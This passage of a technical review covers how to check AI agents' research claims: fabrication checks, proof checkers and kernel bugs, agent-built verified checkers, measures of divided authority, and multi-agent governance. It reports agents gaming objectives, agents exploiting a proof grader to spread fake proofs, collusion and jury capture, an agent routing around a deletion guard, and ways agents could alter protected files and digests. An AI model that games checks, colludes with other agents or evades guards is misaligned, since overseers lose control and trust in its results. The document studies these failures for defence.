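The second step can be too harsh and too lenient. Most of the flagged answers matched a reference answer that the agent had never seen, but did not appear in any command output or source material. Sediqin and colleagues call these answers fabricated, though they say the flag shows a lack of traceable computation, not an intention to cheat. But a model may have worked out the value internally or remembered it from training, in which case the answer is correct but unsupported.

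The check's leniency is easier to measure. When Sediqin and colleagues inserted the reference answer into runs without any source for it, the check flagged 36 of 38. It flagged only 2 of 45 when executed code wrote the same answer. An agent could therefore invent a number and print it from a script, and the check would usually treat the number as computed, a weakness that receipts share.

The repeated runs are a demanding test. If an agent passes a task with probability *p* each time, and every run either passes or fails, then

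P(all five results agree) = *p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵.

An agent that passes 95% of the time has about a 23% chance of at least one failure in five runs, so the audit will label many fairly reliable results unstable. The audit also checks only whether the repeats agree. Gemini 3.6 Flash had one recorded pass that scored 0 in all five repeats, and it still cleared all four checks.

Newer agents did better on some of the checks. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 had copied or untraceable answers in 6% of tasks, compared with 10% for Opus 5, and made 6 confirmed false claims, compared with 17. But its results changed category on 38% of the repeated tasks, up from 22% for Opus 5. An agent's reporting can therefore become more honest while its results become less reliable.

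### Why a followed plan can still give a false finding

A study can follow its contract and still reach a false finding. In the X-ray study, the approved data could contain wrong diagnoses, or the old method could be unusually weak, and the program would still admit the result if the agent followed the plan exactly. Waks and Glocker state that their checks cover only whether a study kept to its approved plan.

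Chance alone produces false findings as well. Suppose people approve 100 studies, and agents carry out every one as planned. Ten of the studies look for effects that exist, and detect eight. The other 90 look for effects that don't exist, but at the usual 5% threshold, four or five of them will still give a "significant" result. The expected share of positive findings that are false is then

(90 × 0.05) / (90 × 0.05 + 8) = 36%.

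The contract prevents the agent from making this worse by running extra tests and hiding them. Lowering the 36% would require better hypotheses, a stricter threshold or replication on new data.

A sound process can also produce research that isn't worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. The study was still too small and contributed nothing new. A contract could have required a larger study, but only if the person approving it had noticed that the planned one was too small.

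### The cost to exploratory work

Researchers often learn what to study by trying things, and a contract that fixes every step would prevent this. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. If each change of direction had needed a person's approval and each approval had taken a day, the agent would have spent its whole six days waiting.

Waks and Glocker propose fixing the rules for adapting the study while leaving its exact course open. For instance, the contract could allow the agent to try any of 50 learning rates on the training data, as long as it records every attempt and uses the test data only once. To go further, the agent can ask for an amendment or start an "exploratory fork", whose results have a weaker status. In the X-ray study, the agent could still report that seeds 13 and 14 did well, but only as an observation for a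 later study to test.

A practical arrangement would be to let the agent explore part of the data without approval, then have a person approve a contract for a final study on data the agent has not seen. This requires enough data for both stages, and someone has to make sure the agent can't reach the data reserved for the final study early.

Contracts could also discourage ambitious work. Waks and Glocker point out that an agent rewarded for the number of admitted claims could propose narrow studies that are almost certain to qualify. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behavior without contracts, as their agents responded to critical reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and rarely by designing a better experiment.

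Requirements can also protect exploration. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents not to start writing for 48 hours, but let a helper agent lift the restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient. Under a study contract, only a person could have lifted it. This would have kept the agents from writing too early, though it couldn't have made them use the extra time well.

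## Proof checkers and what must still be trusted after a check passes

A study contract can show that an agent followed its plan, but not that its finding is true. For a mathematical proof, a small fixed program can check the conclusion itself by checking whether the proof is valid, so agents can produce the proof by any method.

### How a proof checker works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or agents write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Lean and Isabelle, two widely used proof assistants, each have a kernel, a small component that applies the rules of logic. The rest of the program can search for proofs, but only the kernel can accept them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) describes the design behind Isabelle, in which only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. A mistake outside the kernel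 can make a proof fail but can't make a false statement pass.

Some checkers handle only one kind of proof. Suppose a security team asks whether any setting of two switches, *x* and *y*, satisfies four rules:

1. *x* is on or *y* is on.
2. *x* is on or *y* is off.
3. *x* is off or *y* is on.
4. *x* is off or *y* is off.

A solver, which is a program that searches for such settings, answers that there are none. If it had found one, anyone could test it against the rules. A "none" gives the team nothing to test, so the solver adds a certificate:

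5. *x* is on (from 1 and 2).
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4).

To check line 5, the checker assumes that *x* is off. Rule 1 then requires *y* to be on, which breaks rule 2. To check line 6, it starts with *x* on. Rule 3 then requires *y* to be on, which breaks rule 4. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses this example to show that a checker can be much smaller than a solver because it follows the references and never has to search.

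With a proof checker, the producer's honesty matters less than in any of the earlier systems, because an invented step fails the check. Selective reporting is also harmless, because 19 failed attempts do not weaken a valid proof as they would a low *p*-value. But if the checker has a bug, more attempts give an agent more chances to trigger it.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a separate checker, nanoda, both accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug one hour after it was reported.

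Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura points out that the false proof needed two different bugs, one of which nanoda's developer had already fixed. A second checker therefore seems worth running if it is up to date, but past cases give little evidence of how much protection it adds.

Lean's developers have also begun to verify the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but it assumes set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel had to check the proof. Bugs in the compiler, or in the software that runs the compiled program, could still produce a wrong answer. A Rust translation of con-leche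 reduces that risk because it uses a different compiler.

Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. However, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends stronger checks for both.

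### Checkers built by agents that nobody trusts

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, applied this approach to software verification. A tool called Verus checks Rust programs by turning each one into a set of logical questions for a solver called z3. If z3 reports that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the program, so a bug in z3 can lead Verus to accept a faulty program. Philipp's system relies on z3's result only if it comes with a certificate that a verified checker accepts.

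AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote these checkers. They produced about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and no person reviewed the code or proofs. The work has four stages:

1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, which states what an accepted certificate must guarantee. They also prove that a checker meets it, and Isabelle generates a slow reference checker from their definitions.
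2. A person reviews whether the specification says what they meant, and reviewing agents search for counterexamples. After this review, software blocks the implementing agents from changing it.
3. Separate agents write a fast checker in Rust. Verus verifies it against a line-by-line copy of the specification.
4. Another agent rebuilds everything from a clean state and reruns every test before accepting the work.

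An implementing agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence, but it can't edit the specification. This resembles Sion and April's rule that the verifier freezes its first tests before reading the code.

The system certified all 3,726 of z3's answers for 20 programs, but 17 of those programs were small examples from an earlier tutorial or from the project itself, and the other three were the checkers. Philipp acknowledges that this shows the system covers the code it was built for, but doesn't show that it covers Verus programs in general.

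The checkers also exposed faults in established tools. One older checker accepted a "proof" that a solvable problem had no solution, even though the proof's final step had no justification.

### What the agents' own tests missed

Independent reviews, differential testing and mutation testing found problems after the producing agents' own checks had passed. Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. The mutation testing used altered programs, as in Sion and April's experiment.

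| Component | Result of the agents' own checks | Problem | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator for Verus's translation into questions | Full success in every round | Four of six reviews found errors, including one that let a false claim through | Independent review |
| Readers of solver input files | Passed | Six differences in how two programs read the same format | Differential testing |
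| Reader for questions about binary arithmetic | Passed | The tests missed 15 of 18 altered versions, three of which could have led to false certificates | Mutation testing |
| Code that prints the verdict | Verus accepted it | Verus also accepted a version that printed "verified" for every rejected proof | Mutation testing |

The last two rows describe missing protection rather than wrong results. A reviewer found no such fault in the binary-arithmetic reader, but the tests would not have caught one.

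The validator's failure was more serious. In the fourth review, a reviewer wrote a file containing a name that the validator and the checker split up differently. The validator approved one reading and the checker certified the other, so the system reported a false claim as both validated and certified. Each program could pass its own tests because the fault was a mismatch between the two. Philipp fixed this and added a test that compares the two readings on every file in the collection and on two million generated inputs.

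Philipp can't tell which of these problems were honest errors and which came from agents gaming their objectives, but the design doesn't depend on the distinction. A bigger limitation is that almost all the reviewers ran on the same model as the producers, so both could misread a specification in the same way, even though the reviewers worked in separate contexts.

### Attacks on the review process

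Philipp then planted defects to see which ones the system would stop. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, and the validator rejected all 39 attacks on the translation. The ordinary programs that enforced the review process did much worse:

| Planted defect | Accepted before fixes |
|---|---|
| Edit to a frozen specification | 2 of 3 |
| Hidden shortcut in a proof | 2 of 4 |
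| Test that cannot fail | 7 of 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 of 3 |

The software that protected specifications blocked the agents' editing tools but not common shell commands. After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect. Philipp notes that this result shows only that the repairs work against these attacks, because the repairs were written to stop them.

The protection also runs under the agents' own user account, so an agent could in principle change a protected file and then change the stored digest that should reveal the edit. The same problem arises when an agent can write to its own log. Philipp leaves the solution, a separate account or sandbox, to future work.

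An agent can get around a guard without meaning any harm. When one guard blocked the deletion of a leftover copy of the code, the agent in charge tried a lower-level command that the guard didn't cover, but a separate permission system stopped it.

### What stayed in the trusted base

The system removed a great deal from the trusted base, but the remainder is still substantial:

| No longer trusted | Still trusted |
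|---|---|
| The solvers' certified answers | Isabelle's kernel and code generator |
| The certificates | The compilers |
| The last step of Verus's translation | The earlier steps of that translation |
| The agents' code, tests and reports, apart from the components on the right | The programs that read input and print verdicts |
| | The specifications and the tools that protect them |

The specifications matter most because no tool can confirm that they match what someone intended. Freezing a specification prevents later changes but also preserves any mistake already in it.

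Philipp describes two flawed checkers that would pass every automatic check. The specification requires that if the checker accepts a certificate, the problem has no solution. A checker that rejects valid certificates when it sees a particular trigger still meets this requirement, because the requirement doesn't cover rejection. A checker that leaks its input to an outsider also meets it. Philipp didn't build either one, but the argument follows from the specification's wording. A person would have to notice what the specification leaves out.

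Even a published standard can't be taken on trust. In the standard for solver input, Philipp's reviews found a definition with a misplaced parenthesis.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose an agent gives a proof checker this version:

> If *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers, *n* > 2 and *c* ≤ *a*, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

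The proof takes one line. Since *c* ≤ *a*,

*cⁿ* ≤ *aⁿ* < *aⁿ* + *bⁿ*.

The kernel accepts this proof, and rightly so. But the extra condition *c* ≤ *a* has removed everything that made the theorem difficult.

The opposite mistake, writing a formal statement that is false, is easier to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of the theorem that forgets to exclude zero, which Lean counts as a natural number. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it should fail. Requiring a proof therefore protects against false statements, but not against true ones that are too weak.

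*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes subtler mismatches from work by Bastounis and colleagues. In a Lean version of a claimed result about fluid flow, one estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into Lean is faithful. They warn about letting an agent revise its translation until Lean accepts it, because this rewards the agent as much for replacing the author's argument as for translating it.

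Lean code next to a paper can also mislead readers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. This isn't fabrication, because OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but it would be false to describe those 38 or so results as "checked in Lean".

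A tool called comparator can stop an agent from substituting an easier theorem. Someone first writes the intended statement in a reference file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator then checks that the submitted proof has the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. A person still has to read the reference file to make sure it states the intended theorem.

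### One line for Fermat, thousands for the simple groups

How much a person has to read varies enormously, as two very large Lean projects of 2026 show.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| People's part | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally set priorities | Gave the agents an initial plan and directed their work |
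| What the final statement rests on | Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check | About 5,600 crucial lines in an AI-written library |

Dozens of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements for Fermat's theorem, reviewed one another's statements and proved them. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps all the statements in a single tree, so one agent can use a statement in a proof while another is still proving it.

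Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that reviewers caught several false statements early but also made mistakes. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing that a particular case held. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

These reviews saved time, but the truth of the theorem didn't depend on them. Agents can't prove a false lemma if the kernel works, and a lemma that is too weak won't support the next step. Mistakes in the 29,511 intermediate statements could therefore delay the proof but couldn't make the final theorem false. This is an advantage over the research reports in the previous section, where an error in any step could carry into the conclusion.

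Prove2Me's "Proved" label didn't establish that the whole proof was correct, because the platform had checked each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on. Anthropic's team recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project. They then ran comparator, which replayed the whole proof through the kernel, and also ran a slightly modified nanoda. Anthropic had asked Xena's author to examine the code, but he ran out of memory on an ordinary machine and could compile it only after Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores, so even an outside check of a proof this large may depend on the producer's equipment.

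Anthropic has since reproduced the formal proof with a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). It took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Anyone reading the Lean statement has to know that each family and exception is defined correctly. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptions.

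According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out a real group, since the theorem would then be false. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, since the theorem would be true and trivial if one of the "families" accidentally included every finite group. A proof that used the full published argument would make such a mistake unlikely, but someone would still have to read the definitions to rule it out.

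The project also tested the work of human mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding a problem in a published argument and using a different one. The theorem is still true, but the Lean proof doesn't show that the original argument was correct.

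### When to admit a tool's verdict as evidence

Eigner and colleagues separate three things that people can confuse when they say "the check passed": the claim a researcher states, the artefact a tool actually runs, and the verdict the tool reports. A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but someone else has to establish that the artefact matches the claim.

They propose five conditions for admitting a tool:

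1. Its documentation says exactly what a verdict means.
2. It has a suitable record of validation, such as a small trusted kernel or tests against known results.
3. Its version is recorded, so that others can repeat the run.
4. The agent receives its complete output, including warnings and failures.
5. Its basis for trust is known, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or approximation within a stated error.

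The archive search that printed "Found 20 document(s)" would fail the fourth condition because its output did not show its limit. But the condition can help only after someone discovers this. The documentation might describe the search perfectly without mentioning what the formatter leaves out, so an audit like Jeffries's is still necessary.

Even an admissible tool supports only certain conclusions:

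| Tool | What its verdict can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement |
| Symbolic algebra | An identity holds under stated assumptions | Whether checked examples extend to every case |
| Numerical software | A number is right within a tolerance | Cases close to the tolerance |
| Statistical software | The result for the given data and test | Whether these are the data and test described |
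| Physical simulation | The solution of the simplified model | Whether the model and its settings are those described |

Eigner and colleagues recommend using at least two kinds of tool, each working from the original claim. If one tool's code came from another's, both could repeat the same misreading. Agreement between tools is no evidence that they checked the right claim. Eigner and colleagues also acknowledge that they are assuming different kinds of tool fail in different cases.

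In a small demonstration, an agent checked the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37, but proved that the maximum rounds to 0.37. MATLAB could settle neither claim. The agent reported both results and left the researcher to say which reading was meant.

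MATLAB also checked that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. It confirmed this for each of the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6, but the explanation of why these cover every number appeared only in a code comment. The agent flagged this gap in its plain-language account of what MATLAB had checked. The demonstration doesn't show how often the method would catch a misreading, because it covered only two claims, both proposed by an AI, and one AI wrote the code for all three tools.

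Most research claims have less tool support than these. Identities and inequalities often allow an exact check. Results about differential equations, statistics and simulations usually allow only a partial one, because the tool can confirm the calculation but not the choices behind it. Eigner and colleagues say that no such tool covers claims it can't express or empirical claims that need comparison with data from the world. In the X-ray study, a proof checker could confirm that the agent averaged 12 accuracy scores correctly, but not that the patients whose X-rays were labelled "pneumonia" had the disease.

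## Measuring how far authority is divided among agents

Most of the systems described so far divide work among several agents, but the number of agents does not measure how many must cooperate to carry out an action. In Philipp's system, which divided work among many agents, a single agent could still in principle have changed both a frozen specification and its stored digest.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how far authority is divided among agents. They list outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and ask which groups of participants (people or agents) could cause each one. A group is minimal if it can cause the outcome but could not if any one member were removed.

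### One payment, five arrangements

Suppose a company uses agents to pay its suppliers, and the outcome is that money reaches a supplier's account. The table shows what happens to the minimal groups as the company changes the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Minimal groups | Participants needed | A's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent can use the bank account | None | – | 0 |
| A can pay alone | {A} | 1 | 1 |
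| A and B can each pay alone | {A}, {B} | 1 | 1 |
| A prepares payments and B releases them | {A, B} | 2 | 1/2 |
| As above, but C can pay alone in emergencies | {A, B}, {C} | 1 | 1/2 |

Chen and colleagues use the term replication for adding B as a second agent that can pay alone. Either agent could then make a bad payment on its own. Making B the releaser is separation, because neither agent can pay without the other. The emergency route in the last row undoes this separation for the company as a whole, even though A still cannot pay without B.

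Chen and colleagues define three measures. *System authority* is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all. *Authority separation* is the average, over those possible outcomes, of the number of participants needed. The third measure describes one participant *p*:

authority of *p* = average over all listed outcomes of 1/*d*,

where *d* is the size of the smallest minimal group that includes *p*. An outcome that *p* can't help bring about counts as zero. These scores need not add up to 1, so two agents that can each pay alone both score 1.

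### What the measure found in three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, which covered files, networks, databases, user accounts and software releases. These are nine of the configurations:

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Average participants needed | Main agent's authority |
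|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, a person approves | 597 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Codex, a model approves | 597 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 | 0.53 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.84 | 0.34 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.99 | 0.47 |

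In Codex's first mode, the agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval. The average number of participants per outcome is therefore (318 + 2 × 279)/597 ≈ 1.47, and the agent's authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 ≈ 0.76. "Full access" mainly lets the agent bring about those 279 outcomes without approval, and it adds only two new ones, for a total of 599.

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the usual tool, but the agent can still make the same changes in other ways. Plan and Build therefore allow exactly the same outcomes, all with one participant. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the agent's access to the command line and leaves only 76 possible outcomes.

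Adding agents mostly duplicated authority. In Codex, an agent can start helpers with the same authority as its own. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant to look around the code, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own. The authority of Gemini's Investigator is closer to what its intended role requires, at about 0.12, and comes from reading files.

Even a reviewer can hold more authority than reviewing requires. A model that approves Codex's requests can also bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself. Applying least privilege would remove this ability, since a reviewer only has to approve or reject requests.

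The study also compares approval steps, which decide whether to let each request through, with sandboxes, which limit what any command can reach after it starts. Chen and colleagues found weaknesses in how Codex and OpenCode recognised requests that needed approval, and reported them privately to the developers. The agent could act alone where no sandbox applied, but otherwise still needed a reviewer.

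### What the count leaves out

The average weights all outcomes equally. If 598 outcomes each need two participants but a single agent can empty the company's bank account, the average is still 1.998. A designer should also check how many participants are needed for each of the few outcomes that would do the most damage.

The result also depends on finding every route. If the researchers overlooked one, the system may be able to do more than they reported, or need fewer participants, but it can't need more. The scores apply only to the versions they tested, and describe what could happen, not how often it does.

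The method counts a reviewer as a full participant however careless it is. Chen and colleagues note that people approve most of the permission requests they get. A person who approves everything still raises the count from one to two, and so does a reviewing agent started and instructed by the producer. Sion and April would say that such an agent lacks managerial independence. The count is best read as the number of participants who would have to go wrong or be fooled together, and it doesn't measure how likely that is.

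### Approval of exact bytes, and permission to run

AuthorityLens measures a finished system, while *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that tries to divide authority from the start. L3M is an agent harness written in Lean. Each agent has a grant, which lists its permissions. When the agent starts, the harness creates an unforgeable token for each permission, and every tool that touches files, networks or other programs requires the matching token. An agent without the network token gets no network tool at all, rather than one that refuses its requests.

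Eisenach and colleagues' rule is that nobody who can write an action may also authorise it. Agents can edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building a program, but only a person can approve one. The approval is a digest of the bytes the person read, so any edit invalidates it. In the payment example, A could change the amount after B approves "the March invoice from Acme". If B's approval were instead a digest of the full payment instruction, the changed payment would not match it.

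L3M also separates permission to build a program from permission to run it, but a person can give both to one agent. Permission to run a compiled program is part of a grant called `wild`, which also provides a command line outside any sandbox. Most of L3M's guarantees assume that the agent doesn't have `wild`.

L3M makes an exception for small tools. An agent can write a "sealed" program, and the harness offers it to that agent as a tool from the agent's next start. The agent may run the program without a second participant because the harness first checks that the program can use only permissions the agent already has.

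The harness enforces some divisions itself and leaves others to the person who sets it up:

| Built in | Optional |
|---|---|
| An agent can't grant itself permissions | Which permissions the first agent gets |
| A new agent's permissions can't exceed those of the agent that created it | Whether one agent may both build and run programs |
| Only a person can approve a Makefile, and any edit cancels the approval | How carefully the person reads it |
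| In a container (a sealed environment for running programs), a step that can read private source code has no network access, and neither do later steps in the plan | Whether an agent can read private source code and use the network through its other tools |
| The model that reviews risky actions has no tools | Which actions need review, and which model reviews them |

The fourth row matters because Eisenach and colleagues state the principle more broadly, that no process that can read private data should be able to send it. They acknowledge that L3M lets a person give one agent both the project's source code and access to any website.

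The second row also implies that an agent that creates one helper to build programs and another to run them must hold both permissions itself, because neither helper can have a permission that its creator lacks. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the outcome still needs only one participant, the agent at the top. To separate the two duties, a person has to write the grants so that no single agent holds both permissions.

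### Who has to agree to a risky action

By default, L3M reviews any action that the harness can't undo and that a token doesn't limit in advance. The reviewing model reads the proposed action and the agent's reason, and labels the action safe or "wild". The agent can go ahead with a safe action, choose another method or give up. If it insists on an action labelled wild, the reviewer considers its defence. If the agent and reviewer still disagree, a person decides.

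The agent and either the reviewer or the person are therefore enough to approve an action. When nobody is present, the harness rejects disputed actions by default. But the user can choose a setting that approves them all, and the agent can then get an action approved on its own by insisting on it, even though the reviewer still runs and appears in the log.

The default reviewer is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if no smaller one is configured. Eisenach and colleagues call review an extra layer of defence and rely on the tokens to enforce the boundary. They prove in Lean that individual checks work, for example that no agent can grant itself permissions and that reviews always end. They do not prove that the checks together make a session safe, and an agent that follows malicious text can still do any damage its grant allows.

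### A fixed rule with false information

A company could replace the releasing agent with an ordinary program, which can't be persuaded or become careless. Suppose the program applies this rule:

release the payment if amount ≤ $10,000 and the supplier is approved.

If A fills in both the amount and the words "supplier approved", the program will release a payment to anyone A chooses, up to the limit. The program applies the rule as its author intended, but to false information. The payment appears to need two participants, but A can trigger it alone.

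*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), from IBM France, proposes a model for large organisations called AAM/5C. One layer of software proposes an action, another decides on it by fixed rules, and a third issues the authorisation. A further program checks the authorisation before the action is carried out. The paper states explicitly that the model guarantees a verified authorisation for every action it lets through, provided that this program works and covers every route, nobody has stolen the keys, and the action carried out is the one the program checked.

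A decision could meet all of these conditions even if the facts behind it were false, as with a payment to a false supplier. Goujon therefore adds a condition to the separation of powers. No other layer can by itself widen what the system permits, as long as intact components confirm the information that the deciding layer receives. Goujon presents this as a reasoned argument, not a proof, and the book contains no measurements.

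But a component can certify false information, as with a valid receipt for bad data. A better design would have the program look up the supplier in a register that A can't edit. Whoever maintains the register could then approve a false supplier, but A could no longer do so alone.

### When honest agents can object but not act

A pair of agents protects the company only if they don't collude. Besides making similar mistakes, agents can influence one another or coordinate. Two Google DeepMind studies examined what happens when many agents share their work and some of them cheat.

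In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Paglieri and colleagues had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents had a message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. According to tbreak (2026), they solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a weakness in the proof-grading program, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems had fake proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and had not planned to test for cheating.

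All the agents ran on the same model, and their instructions said that proofs had to be genuine. Even so, 9% spread the fake proofs, and another 5% started honestly but joined in. A further 24% investigated the fakes, warned others, complained or stopped work, while 62% never noticed. The objectors could not remove anything from the library or penalise another agent, and nobody was reading the complaints as they arrived. By Chen and colleagues' measure, a single agent could add a fake proof, but even all the agents together could not remove one.

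### Juries that a coalition can capture

The second study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (posted December 4, 2026), gave agents that power. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. Most of the agents ran on newer Gemini 4 models.

When the agents had no means of governing themselves, 44% to 50% of the proofs in the libraries they produced were fraudulent. With those means, they withdrew every fraudulent proof in the tests, expelled every offender and penalised no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

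The weak point was that a coordinated coalition of about half the agents could take over juries of fellow agents and use them to expel honest ones. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted this better.

A simple model shows why about half is a dangerous share. Suppose a jury has *n* members, an odd number, drawn at random from a population in which a share *q* belongs to the coalition. Coalition members vote together, and the jury decides by majority. Then

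P(the coalition controls the jury) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *qᵏ*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from *n*.

| Coalition's share | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

The 14% row matches the share of agents that cheated in the September study. If everyone else had judged honestly, random juries would have handled them well. Larger juries reduce a coalition's chance of control when it is a minority of the agents, but increase it when it is a majority. Expelling honest agents also makes further expulsions easier. If a coalition of 50 out of 100 expels ten honest agents, its share rises to 56%, and its chance of controlling the next jury of five rises from 50% to about 60%.

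If a coalition's members aren't eligible to serve on a police jury, the coalition can't gain seats by growing. But the whole system then depends on the few agents who are eligible and on whoever appoints them, so all of them belong to the trusted base. The task also suited juries unusually well, because anyone can inspect a Lean proof. Jurors would have much less evidence for judging whether a literature review was fair.

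### Copies of one model, and what they can see

The likelihood of a coalition depends partly on which agents are involved. *More than Independent* (2026) gave copies of one model the same four-question quiz, put only some of the answers in each copy's private notes, and measured how often the copies colluded. Averaged over five models, collusion rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128.

For up to 16 copies, the researchers could closely predict the collusion rate from the behaviour of pairs by assuming that each copy acted independently. With 64 or 128 copies, most models colluded more than this method predicted, because the copies responded to what many others had already written. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the two models on their own, weighted by their numbers. Each model tended to choose different titles, so its copies formed a separate community.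 This is a reason to choose jurors from a different model than the agents they judge, although the experiment used a quiz, which is very different from a jury.

Openness has mixed effects. In the September study, the shared library spread the fake proofs but also let honest agents discover them. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) tested systems in which agents monitored one another during an attack. Showing everyone what the monitors did, including whom they punished, increased the group's losses. The experiment could not separate the effect of seeing other agents misbehave from the effect of seeing the monitors' decisions. A designer could meanwhile give the jury the full record and show the other agents only the final decision. The study suggests testing this arrangement but did not try it.

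## How to measure how much fabrication a separation removes

Measuring how often agents go wrong together requires running the system on reports already known to be true or false, counting the false reports it accepts and the true ones it rejects, and repeating the run with one part of the architecture changed. This rate cannot be determined just by counting how many agents must go wrong together.

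### Labels that two people apply alike

Suppose an agent reports that its model scored 0.87, but 0.87 was the score of a different model in the same log. Labellers may disagree about whether this is fabrication or a mistake, so the labelling rules have to cover such cases before anyone counts fabrications.

*Beyond fabrication* sorts 256 numbers from agent-written papers into four groups: *traceable*, *wrong source* (the value exists in the agent's files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run), *not found*, and *not a claim*, such as a setting. About four in five of the unsupported numbers (*wrong source* or *not found*) had a wrong source, so counting only *not found* as fabrication gives about a fifth of the rate that counting both gives. The two groups also need different checks, because searching the files for the reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers with a wrong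 source. A number that is *not found* isn't necessarily invented, since the agent may have computed it and not saved it.

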